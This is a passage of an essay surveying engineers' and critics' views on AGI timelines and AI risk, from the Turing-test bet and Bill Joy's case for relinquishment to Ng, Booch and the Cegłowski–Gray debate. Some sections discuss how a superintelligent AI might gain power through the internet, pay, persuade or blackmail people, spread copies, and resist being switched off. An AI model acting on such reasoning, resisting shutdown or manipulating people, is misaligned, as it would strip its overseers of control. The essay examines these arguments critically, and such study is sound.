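The bet's committee, which includes Kapor or his representative, would also probably choose judges who know how language models fail, whereas Jones and Bergen used whoever signed up. They recommend trying expert judges and tests of an hour or more, so they don't claim to have settled a bet of this kind.

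Kapor's bet allows only text, but a bet on speech would look safer for him. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation in English, listeners judged the most convincing system to be human 38 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for real speakers.

In June 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a teenage boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have claimed victory in his bet, but Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported that he didn't accept the result. He published a transcript of his own chat with the program and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

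As of October 2026, there were no public reports of an official session or a concession by either man. In May, the Argentine newspaper La Nación reported that Kurzweil still predicted 2029 for the test and thought the date might prove conservative (*Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*). In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave him an 85 percent chance on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Kurzweil has until the end of 2029, and either man can call for an earlier session if he pays for it.

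People would still disagree about machine intelligence if a machine passed the Turing test. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes people who think language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, people who agree they have passed but deny they are intelligent, and people who deny they have passed. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the teaching company Coursera, would rather replace the test. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), he proposed a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a machine would have to do a skilled person's work over several days. This would measure artificial general intelligence without requiring the machine to pretend to be human.

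### Lanier's objection

Jaron Lanier, who popularised the term "virtual reality" and works at Microsoft, objects to the Turing test for a different reason. In his book *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), he argued that when a judge can't tell a person from a machine, the machine may have become more intelligent, or the judge may have lowered the standard for intelligence.

Lanier thought people gave up their own judgement all the time to fit what software could handle. Before the financial crisis of 2008, bankers trusted supposedly intelligent software to judge credit risks. Teachers prepare students for standardised tests so that an algorithm will rate them highly. Some of the results from San Diego fit his suspicion. Small talk came up in 61 percent of the games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, so most participants never demanded much intelligence.

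Lanier also objects that calling a language model an intelligent being hides the people who wrote the text it learned from. His April 2023 New Yorker essay, "There Is No A.I.", describes a language model as a form of social collaboration because it combines the work of millions of people in new ways. His favourite example is translators. Online translation services constantly need new examples because language changes every day, but the people who supply them go unpaid while they lose work to the software. He proposes "data dignity", a system that would trace an output back to the people who influenced it most and pay them.

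His point about credit would stand even if the machines were as capable as their makers claim, so it can't show that they aren't. Doctors also learned most of what they know from other people, and patients don't doubt their competence for that reason. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, so some machine skill doesn't come from human examples.

Lowered standards are a more serious problem for claims about human-like intelligence, but only when people judge the machine by their impression of it. Expecting less of a machine doesn't make its program compile or its proof hold. Lanier's warning therefore applies most to chat, companionship and writing style, and least to the technical work on which engineers mostly base their AGI forecasts.

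### Carmack's small program

John Carmack believes AGI is within reach and has worked on it full time since 2022, when he founded Keen Technologies with $20 million from investors. In an interview with Dallas Innovates in early 2023, he predicted that the code for AGI would be tens of thousands of lines long, which one person could write. A web browser or an operating system has millions of lines. He guessed that fewer than six key insights were missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope.

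He had two main reasons. Deep learning had made great progress with fairly simple ideas, so he expected the remaining ones to be simple too. And like Kurzweil, he argued from the small size of the genome.

Language models support his claim about the length of the code. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, another well-known AI programmer, published nanochat, which trains and runs a small chatbot with about 8,000 lines of code. A leading model is much larger than the code that produces it, containing hundreds of billions of numbers learned in training, which takes a data centre. One person might well write the program for AGI, but might lack the computing power to run it long enough for it to learn anything, and even a short program can be very hard to find.

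Carmack put the chance of initial success by 2030 at 60 percent. By success he meant a system that shows "signs of life" comparable to a small child, perhaps one with learning difficulties. Engineers and developmental psychologists could then work on educating it. His estimate is therefore compatible with expecting machines to do most human jobs only in the 2040s.

This picture is also why he doubts a fast takeoff. The first such system would start with a child's abilities and need a lot of expensive hardware. In a 2022 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he argued that it couldn't simply spread across the internet, because the connections between ordinary computers are far too slow for a program that moves so much data. This is a good argument about training, but it is weaker afterward, because a finished model runs on a small fraction of the machines that trained it, and its owner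 can start thousands of copies that don't need fast links to one another.

Carmack has also said that safety work should wait until the systems take shape, because until then people can only speculate about what they are trying to make safe. The history of the field partly supports this view, since much early writing on AI safety was about a machine that pursues a single fixed goal, and applying those ideas to language models took a lot of rethinking.

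Waiting is risky because safety research takes time too. Stuart Russell has compared the situation to learning that an asteroid will hit the Earth in fifty years, when nobody would suggest starting work in year forty-five. Carmack can answer that a slow takeoff leaves enough time, but that answer is riskier given his belief that the missing ideas fit on a few envelopes. If they do, anyone who sees them can copy them, and a hundred imitations could soon follow the first working system. Language models have also already taken shape, so they meet his condition for starting safety work, whatever their connection to AGI.

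### A robot that plays Atari

Carmack avoids language models in his own research. At a conference in Edmonton in May 2025, he showed a robot that plays Atari video games on a real console. A camera watches the screen, motors move the joystick, and the program learns as it plays.

DeepMind's software had learned to play dozens of Atari games by 2015, but it used a simulated console that waited for it to choose each move, and it needed about 38 days' worth of play to learn a game. The human tester it competed against had practised for about two hours. Carmack used a real console, which doesn't wait. He found that delays between seeing and acting, which a simulation leaves out, badly hurt standard learning methods. The joystick mechanism was imperfect, and getting the program to read its score from the screen was surprisingly difficult.

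Carmack was more interested in what happens when a program learns one game after another. A child who has played ten games learns the eleventh faster and still remembers the first. Programs trained with existing methods tend to lose their skill at old games as they learn new ones, and they gain little or nothing from earlier experience. He regards this as one of the central unsolved problems on the way to AGI.

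The experiments illustrate his objection to language models, which is that a model trained on everything written about Atari still hasn't learned to play by playing. They also show how much his preferred approach still lacks. If the program can't yet carry over what it learned from one 1980s game to the next, signs of life by 2030 would require someone to find several of his envelope-sized ideas soon. He gave his 60 percent estimate before he had these results.

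### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led Tesla's computer vision team. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He used OpenAI's old definition of AGI, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, though he noted that many people now leave out physical work.

Companies were calling 2025 the "year of agents", but Karpathy said this would be the decade of agents. He said nobody employed an agent as they would an intern because agents weren't yet intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well, and didn't learn on the job. Unlike a person, a language model doesn't remember what it was told in an earlier conversation unless someone supplies notes.

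Karpathy also thought the main method for improving agents was wasteful. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts, including any wrong turns. The model does minutes of work and gets one piece of information at the end, which he compared to sucking supervision through a straw. A person would review the attempt and work out which parts had helped.

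His years at Tesla gave him another reason for caution. A self-driving car that works 90 percent of the time makes a good demonstration, but getting from 90 to 99 percent took about as much work as getting to 90, and getting to 99.9 took about as much again. Agents have a similar problem. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 100-step task without an error only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will do so 90 percent of the time.

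Karpathy said that AI companies were summoning ghosts, not building animals. Evolution gives an animal a body and instincts before it learns anything, whereas a language model starts by imitating what people have written. This is close to Kapor's description of the library-trained machine, except that Karpathy thinks such a model can become extremely useful.

He openly based his ten-year estimate on intuition from about fifteen years in the field, not on a calculation. He felt that the problems were solvable but hard, and that this averaged out to ten years. He later said that ten years should count as optimistic, even if it sounded pessimistic compared with what people said at AI parties in San Francisco.

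Part of his evidence soon went out of date. In the interview he said that coding agents had been little help with nanochat because they kept pushing his unusual code back towards standard patterns. In December 2025 he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In January he reported that within weeks he had gone from writing about 80 percent of his code by hand to leaving about 80 percent to agents, which he described as the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades.

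In March 2026 Karpathy let an agent work on its own to improve the training of nanochat. It changed the code, ran a five-minute experiment and kept the change if the result was better. After about 700 attempts in two days it had found some 20 improvements, which together reduced the training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already tuned that code by hand for months. The task suited an agent unusually well, because each experiment was short and ended in a single number that showed whether the change had worked.

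These posts show that one of the weaknesses he listed in October had shrunk within months, which is a reason to shorten his ten-year estimate somewhat, though none of them gives a new date for AGI. They don't show similar progress in learning on the job, which he and Carmack both consider essential. An agent that tries 700 changes and keeps 20 hasn't become any better at choosing which change to try next.

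## Why did Bill Joy want some research given up?

Bill Joy thought it would be too late to start safety work once AI systems take shape, which is when John Carmack would start it. In his April 2000 essay for Wired, Joy complained that the Pugwash conferences on nuclear arms control had started about fifteen years too late, and he wanted his own field to do better. Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, asked scientists to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge altogether.

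### What Joy read after he met Kurzweil

In 1998, Ray Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, which quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about dependence on machines. Joy began showing the passage to friends and watching their reaction when they learned who had written it. The passage also describes a future in which people keep control of the machines, but only a small elite runs them. The elite would no longer need anyone else's work, so everyone else would live at its mercy. Joy had no sympathy for Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, but he saw some merit in the reasoning.

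Joy found further reason for concern in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec wrote that when the isthmus of Panama joined the Americas, mammals from the north displaced almost all the marsupials of the south within a few thousand years. He expected robots to do the same to people in a completely free market, by competing for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought taxes on robot industries might delay this for a long while.

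Joy flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose judgement he trusted more than anyone's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He may well be right, but people can also get used to something that harms them. Kaczynski's scenario is gradual too, since people hand decisions over to machines one at a time.

### When would the hardware suffice?

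Until 1999 Joy expected Moore's law to end in about 2010. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules replace transistors, had become practical. Joy concluded that Moore's law could hold for another thirty years. He wrote that by 2030 manufacturers would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That assumes about twenty doublings, one every eighteen months.

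Joy's prediction of a millionfold increase in computing power has held up better than his reason for it, which was molecular electronics. A fast personal computer in 2000 could do roughly a billion arithmetic operations per second. In 2022, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which uses a silicon chip, reached about a million times that in low-precision arithmetic. Joy expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative by 2010, but it never grew into an industry.

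Joy then argued that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030 and that it would then be "only a small step" to a robot species that copies itself. He offered very little support for either claim. He had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, and he didn't explain how anyone would write the software for one. Paul Allen later made the same complaint about Kurzweil.

Joy knew how software fails. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, and he thought they were still nowhere near it. He had once taken this as a sign that thinking machines were very far off. In the essay, he instead concluded that engineers overestimate their ability to design things, so a very powerful technology probably won't turn out as they plan. Linus Torvalds argued in 2015 that unreliability would confine neural networks to narrow jobs. Joy assumed, more accurately, that people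 would build powerful systems anyway and put up with the faults.

### Why these technologies seemed worse than the bomb

Joy feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics more than nuclear weapons for two main reasons. He thought people could use them with knowledge alone, which could lead to what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also thought their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once.

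Copying matters because repeated doubling quickly produces huge numbers. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes can double 72 times in a day. That would produce about 5 × 10²¹ bacteria, weighing around 5,000 tonnes at a trillionth of a gram each. Real bacteria run out of food long before then. But Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had imagined artificial "bacteria" tough enough to eat almost anything, which could reduce all life to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo" problem. Joy thought a simple laboratory accident might cause it.

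Self-replication makes a single mistake or attack far more destructive, and the spread of knowledge increases the number of people who could cause one. Joy saw both dangers in all three technologies. His main concern about genetic engineering was that it would make a "White Plague" possible, through war, accident or terrorism. In Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, a molecular biologist driven mad by the murder of his family releases a contagious disease.

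He also argued that companies were developing the new technologies for profit and under pressure from competitors, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons. He added that nobody made money by publicising the dangers.

Computer programs can copy themselves too. Joy, who had worked on networks for most of his career, considered this a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or a network. He underestimated the harm it could do. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread to computers in British hospitals, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. As people depend more on networks, a worm that attacks only computers can do them more harm.

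### Relinquishment and how to check it

Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people would agree not to develop the technologies that are too dangerous and would limit research into the knowledge behind them. He chose this after rejecting the alternatives. Some people proposed settling other planets, but he objected that this would abandon almost everyone and that the settlers might take the danger with them. Drexler wanted a nanotechnological "immune system" for the biosphere, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also thought no shield against the dangerous technologies would be ready in time.

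Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States had realised that these weapons took enormous effort to create but were easy for others to copy, so developing them would make the country less safe. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed.

Joy admitted that compliance would be hard to verify, and harder the more a forbidden activity looked like a legitimate one. Inspectors could detect nuclear tests and measure radioactivity, but a laboratory that makes medicines can look much like one that makes weapons. He therefore wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in buildings. People would lose some privacy, and companies would need new protection for their trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to swear something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke the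 rules, even at great personal sacrifice.

Joy's favourite example doesn't support his plan for verifying compliance. He called for a system "similar to that for biological weapons", but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 2001, a year after Joy's essay, the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections. The convention shows that a country will sometimes give up a weapon it doesn't want, but not that it can know whether its rivals have done the same.

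In 2010, the law professor John McGinnis extended the objection to AI. He argued that states could easily hide AI research, and that scientists who had sworn an oath would still face pressure from governments and the temptation of money. He preferred to help safe AI advance faster than other kinds.

AI has since become easier to inspect in one respect, because companies train the leading models in data centres that use as much electricity as a town, with chips that only a few factories can make. Those chips are more like enriched uranium than like the freely available knowledge Joy had in mind. But anyone who obtains a copy of a finished model's files can run it on much less equipment, so Joy's pessimism about verification still applies to how people use AI.

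Joy also never listed the research he wanted to stop, so relinquishment could mean anything from banning a few experiments to closing whole fields. He accepted golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, if its developers took proper care. Relinquishment goes further than the 2026 letter calling for slower AI development, since people who slow down can still reach the same knowledge later.

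Biologists have recently tried the narrow version. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal Science that nobody should create "mirror" bacteria, a goal some of them had worked towards. These bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop them. Researchers identifying a specific danger and stopping before it exists is very close to what Joy asked for, though nobody knows yet whether the restraint will last.

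### Brown and Duguid: society has brakes

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, published the best-known reply within weeks. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) attacked Joy's premise that technology was racing ahead with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid accused him of tunnel vision for looking at technology without considering the people around it.

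Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s, enthusiasts predicted a small reactor in every home, while pessimists predicted an apocalypse. Both overlooked the protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties that slowed nuclear development drastically. Brown and Duguid saw the same thing happening to genetic engineering. Within about a year, the agricultural company Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds, and another company, Cargill, had met protests over its patents. Consumers were also boycotting modified foods.

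They were right that Joy had left out these forces, but their examples are less reassuring than they look. A nuclear power station is expensive and impossible to hide, so protesters and regulators know where to find it. Joy argued that the new technologies would have neither feature. A consumer boycott can stop a company from selling seeds, but it can't stop someone who works in secret and has nothing to sell. Engineered crops also kept spreading in the Americas despite the protests.

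Brown and Duguid argued more successfully against Joy's timetable. They said that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that futurists treat all the later steps as trivial once someone has taken the first. Drexler and another leading nanotechnologist, Ralph Merkle, had worked at the Xerox research centre that Brown directed. Their simulations showed that molecular machines were possible in theory, but nobody had laid out a detailed route from a simulation to a working device. Brown and Duguid expected useful molecular machines to be decades away, and they were right.

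Their claims about robots have held up less well. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language, learning, common sense or social skills. Language models have since made the claim about language obsolete. The claim about learning has lasted better, since Carmack and Andrej Karpathy both still list learning on the job as an unsolved problem.

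Brown and Duguid ended by comparing Joy with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would lead to mass starvation, and H. G. Wells, who feared that technology would crush society. They argued that such warnings help prevent the disasters they predict, because people respond to them. If so, Joy was right to give his warning. The treaties and oaths he proposed are social controls too, so he and his critics disagreed largely about whether society would develop such controls without a deliberate plan.

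### Bringsjord: fear the people who use robots

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, attacked the robotics part of Joy's essay. He argued that it fails to show a dark future, and that people should worry about what some of us may do with robots. *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, a student essay (Simon, 2020), describes how Bringsjord made his case with a laboratory robot called PERI. PERI could hold on to a ball that represented the Earth, or drop it. The people who controlled the robot made that decision, so the robot didn't choose between good and evil. In a second experiment, PERI did whatever a program could prove to be advisable from a set of rules, but people had written that program too. Adding a random element would make the robot's actions surprising, but it wouldn't make the robot free.

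The philosopher John Sullins replied that upbringing and culture "program" people too, so by this standard people wouldn't be moral agents either. Simon answers that nobody designs a child the way an engineer designs a robot. Joy's fear doesn't depend on whether machines have free will. Kaczynski's scenario doesn't require the machines to seize power wilfully, and Joy reads it as an example of unintended consequences. He knew from his own work that a program with no will can do things its programmers never intended.

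Bringsjord also objected to the idea that people could download themselves into machines, because it assumes that a person is a kind of software. This is a fair objection to Kurzweil and Hillis, who looked forward to such downloading, but it has little force against Joy, who doubted that the result would still be human.

With two colleagues, Bringsjord also proposed a way to keep robots safe. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, took Joy to be claiming that nobody can ensure that robots behave ethically. Their method works as follows:

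1. People choose an ethical code, such as a hospital's rules on who may withhold pain medication and when.
2. They translate it into a deontic logic, a formal language for what is permitted, forbidden or obligatory.
3. They describe the robot's surroundings in the same language, down to the floor plan.
4. The robot may act only if it has a proof that the action is permissible. When the logic can't settle a question, a person does.

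A proof has an advantage over testing, because a robot that behaved well in every test may still misbehave in the next case. But the proof is reliable only if it starts from an accurate description of the world. A robot that mistakes one patient for another can prove that the wrong injection is permissible. The method is harder to apply to today's AI systems, because their behaviour comes from training and nobody has a complete set of rules to reason about. Companies therefore rely mostly on the kind of testing that Bringsjord and colleagues considered unreliable.

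Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, saw part of this problem early. He argued in his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that an intelligent machine must learn its own model of the world from experience, and that this model could override rules written in logic. The symposium had rejected his paper, so he had a grievance, but his argument is good. He also complained that Bringsjord, who doubted that intelligent machines were possible, had raised the social problems in Joy's essay only to dismiss them.

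Bringsjord's reply leaves much of Joy's case unanswered. Joy feared misuse by individuals and small groups at least as much as runaway robots, and Bringsjord agrees that people are the danger. A safety method that responsible engineers adopt won't restrain someone who doesn't want a safe robot.

### Kurzweil: give up less and defend more

Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real. In a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which a website reposted as *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, he credited Joy's essay with prompting a debate about promise and peril. But he rejected Joy's premise that no defence could work and that relinquishment was the only option.

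Kurzweil argued that giving up whole fields would be cruel as well as impractical. Someone would have to tell millions of cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled because others might misuse the same technology. A broad ban would also require something like a totalitarian state, and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He supported only narrow restraint, such as a ban on machines that can reproduce on their own in the wild. For everything else he relied on defences, citing computer viruses, which programmers keep in check by responding quickly to each new one.

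The comparison with computer viruses understates the danger of disease. A company can restore a computer from a backup, and a defence that arrives a week late still prevents most of the damage, but people die during a week's delay in stopping a disease. The COVID-19 pandemic was a fair test of how fast medicine can respond. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, which was extraordinarily fast, but more than a million people had already died.

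The same episode also supports Kurzweil, because vaccine designers could start within days thanks to the public genome. But a genome is also the kind of knowledge that might help someone build a weapon. Any rule on dangerous biology has to deal with this conflict, since neither publishing nor withholding is always right.

Joy's and Kurzweil's views were closer than their reputations suggest, since Joy accepted that defence was worth a major effort and Kurzweil accepted that some knowledge is too dangerous to publish. In October 2005 they wrote a joint article in The New York Times criticising the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. They wanted to keep the genome out of circulation and called for a large programme to develop defences against new viruses.

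### Gray goo and mail-order viruses

Self-replicating nanotechnology is the part of Joy's essay that has aged worst. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years. More than 25 years later, nobody has built a general-purpose one. *The End of the World*, a reading list by the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, points to 2001 articles by the chemists Richard Smalley and George Whitesides on why gray goo is unlikely. Smalley argued that an assembler's "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, and so would be too bulky and too sticky to place other atoms precisely. Drexler disputed this, but in 2004 he argued that molecular manufacturing didn't need free-living replicators and that nobody would create one by accident.

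Later events have given much more support to Joy's warning about knowledge. In 2002, researchers in New York State made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and mail-order pieces of DNA. In 2017, a Canadian team revealed that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in a similar way for about $100,000. Neither group needed a rare material. Torvalds's rule for security bugs found with AI relies on a similar idea about widely available tools.

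Still, knowledge alone has not been enough. Both virus teams were expert virologists with well-equipped laboratories. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and wanted to kill large numbers of people, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed. Much laboratory work requires practical skills that people learn by doing it. Joy was right that materials would stop being the main obstacle, but he underestimated how much of an obstacle skill would remain. It therefore matters how well AI can teach or replace such skills.

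### How engineers responded, and what Joy did next

The press took the essay seriously. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called it a landmark and well worth reading, but noted that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the Unabomber quotation. Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) recalled that Joy had been in the news two years earlier promoting Jini, Sun's new networking technology. According to Singularity Weblog, some critics called him a Luddite. Joy had expected that, and in the essay he listed his work on Unix, microprocessors and Java to show that he wasn't one.

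Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, described the essay as a challenge to technologists to consider the moral issues of their work. Few took it up, and in 2001 Joy remarked that the industry had hardly responded. In the essay, Joy complains that people who knew about the dangers seemed "strangely silent" or said that the worries were not new. Kuipers was an exception. He considered the threat real and thought computer scientists had a duty to be informed about it, though he was optimistic that solutions existed.

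Joy had written that he would be morally obliged to stop working on software if he came to believe that making it more reliable made the world more dangerous. He left Sun in 2003, but evidently not for that reason. In an interview with Wired that year, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, he said that he tried to work on things that wouldn't happen without him, and that not all of them benefited from his being at Sun. He later became a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which in 2006 started a $200 million fund for defence against pandemics and biological attacks. By then he was putting more effort into such defences than his essay would suggest.

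Joy has said little in public about AI since ChatGPT appeared. Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE* announces a talk by him on computing from 1975 to 2025 "and beyond", which was to include the future of AI. It also describes him as an investor in and unpaid adviser to Nodra, an AI venture. No statement by him has turned up on whether he would apply relinquishment to today's AI systems.

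## Do engineers think AI is dangerous now?

Bill Joy's essay covered several technologies and several kinds of harm. By 2015, engineers were mostly arguing about a narrower danger, a machine far more intelligent than people that pursues its own goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described this danger in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking shared his concern. Several engineers replied that the fear was misplaced, and Andrew Ng and Grady Booch still think so in 2026. But more than a thousand people who work on AI, including leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, have asked the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown.

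### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before he moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he explained why he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil. He compared the problem to overpopulation and pollution on Mars, which may be killing people there hundreds of years from now but which nobody can do anything productive about today. He made the same point in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*: "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

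Ng had a technical reason for thinking the danger was far off. Translation programs had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people learn very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He worried more about jobs, which he thought machines might take over faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. In 2017 he told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB) that talk of evil AI was covering up that problem.

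Ng was right that better translation needed a new algorithm, but that algorithm, the transformer, arrived only two years later. Language models built on it now translate between English and Chinese very well. They still need far more text than a person does, so his observation about human learning holds, but it didn't show how long the next advance would take.

Ng's comparison with Mars also assumes that early work is useless. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. Russell's comparison fits a field in which companies spend heavily to reach human-level AI. Ng's was more apt in 2015, when the route there was less clear than it is now.

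Cal Newport, a computer scientist, makes a more recent version of Ng's argument in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* He says he will worry about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. As evidence that superintelligence is far off, he wrote that the best coding models struggled with anything beyond basic demonstrations. That evidence is now out of date, since Linus Torvalds gave an AI much of the work on a difficult kernel fix in August 2026. Newport's larger point, that nobody has shown how an AI could build a whole new cutting-edge system alone, has held up better.

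### Booch: teach it, and keep the plug

Booch based his reassurance on a system he wanted to build. A radio signal takes about 13 minutes on average to reach Mars, too long for controllers in Houston to help in an emergency, so the spacecraft has to carry its own mission control. In his 2017 TED talk, *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, Booch said this called for something like HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but without its homicidal tendencies.

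Booch thought engineers could avoid those tendencies because they teach such systems with examples instead of programming them. An AI legal assistant would learn a body of law, and he expected it to learn the mercy and justice in that law as well. He would trust it at least as much as a well-trained person.

Training passes on some human values, as most conversations with a chatbot show. But a system trained on legal texts also learns how people break the law, and a system can describe mercy accurately without acting mercifully. Training scores also only roughly measure what the trainers want.

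Booch's other main argument was that a superintelligence would have to control every part of the world to be a threat, because HAL threatened its crew only by controlling every part of the ship. He saw nobody building an AI that controls the weather, the tides or "capricious, chaotic humans". Such a machine would also have to compete with human economies for resources, and in the end, he said, "we can always unplug them". He called the worry a dangerous distraction from more immediate questions, such as how to organise society when it needs less human labour.

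Booch holds much the same view today. In the February 2026 Oxide and Friends podcast episode *Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future with Grady Booch*, he said he had given the talk because Bostrom's book annoyed him. He now also argues that language models are incapable of abductive reasoning, which means going from data to a theory that explains the data. He said a model trained on all the science published up to the mid-1800s would never discover cells or viruses.

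Biologists already knew about cells by then, but viruses support Booch's point. The claim that the design of language models rules out abduction is harder to accept. A programmer who works out the cause of a bug from its symptoms is reasoning abductively, and AI agents now do this every day, though sometimes badly. Even if Booch is right about scientific theories, a program doesn't need to come up with a new theory to break into a computer.

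Booch does take precautions against accidents. He treats a language model as an energetic intern who needs guidance, and he checks its work before he puts any of it in his production code. He most fears "the rise of billionaires who wish to use these things to increase their power".

### The idea that eats smart people

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, made the most entertaining case against the fear of superintelligence in Zagreb in October 2016. The text of his talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), has the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He began by setting out the premises that he thought Bostrom needed:

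1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, which engineers could in principle copy.
3. No physical law limits intelligence to the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An electronic mind would develop at the speed of electronics, not of people.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

Cegłowski mostly attacked the last two and the step from intelligence to power. Matthew Gray replied to 22 of Cegłowski's arguments in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017).

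Cegłowski doubted that intelligence alone would give an AI power. He asked his audience to imagine Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. If the cat doesn't want to go, Hawking's far greater intelligence won't help him. A new AI would have no body, so it would have to persuade people to act for it, and it might understand people no better than we understand cats.

Gray answered that an AI doesn't need a body if it has an internet connection, which is enough to trade shares, rent computers and hire staff. An AI that needed to move a cat could pay someone to do it. People are also easier to influence than cats, because we act on language and abstract ideas and others can persuade, employ or blackmail us. Gray has the better argument about whether an AI needs a body. Cegłowski's example still shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee control, but a machine could do a lot of damage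 without controlling everyone.

Cegłowski also doubted that a complex mind would have a simple goal. Bostrom's critics and supporters often discuss an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paper clips. Cegłowski thought such an AI would more likely write poems about paper clips. He also doubted that intelligence necessarily brings ambition, and gave the example of a roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft.

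Gray replied that a complicated system can serve a simple goal, as a company does when it tries to maximise its value. If an AI ranks its plans by the expected number of paper clips, it will choose the factory over the poem. He added that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can achieve more while it is running.

Neither Cegłowski nor Gray had language models like today's to examine. These models learn a jumble of tendencies from human writing, which is closer to Cegłowski's picture. But companies then train agents to finish tasks, because that is what customers pay for, and this training pushes them towards Gray's picture.

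Cegłowski's argument from childhood resembles François Chollet's argument, made a year later, that a mind develops only through contact with the world. Cegłowski concluded that people might have to look after a young AI for decades. Gray compared this with a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, or 100,000 visits in all. Britain's National Health Service handles about that many in 3.6 hours, so a system that learned from one year of its records would have the equivalent of some 50,000 years of practice.

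The arithmetic is right, but a record contains only what somebody wrote down, and reading about a treatment is different from trying one. Gray also guessed wrongly that AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaGo Zero, had played about as many training games as its opponent Lee Sedol. Its developers used some 30 million games that it had played against itself, while someone who played ten games a day for thirty years would reach about 110,000. Ng was right about how machines learn, since AlphaGo needed hundreds of times more experience than a person, but it got that experience much sooner, so Gray was right about how long learning takes them.

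### Should we judge the argument or the people?

Cegłowski's favourite objection, which doesn't depend on any of this, is that belief in superintelligence looks much like a cult from outside. He imagined people in robes coming to your door and proving, with arguments you can't refute, that a UFO will land in two years. He thought you should still send them away, because everything else about them suggests that they belong to a cult. In his view, belief in superintelligence also promises something like a god and immortality, it is urgent, and its believers need money. He also thought it encouraged powerful people in Silicon Valley to imitate the machine they feared, and his main example was Sam Altman.

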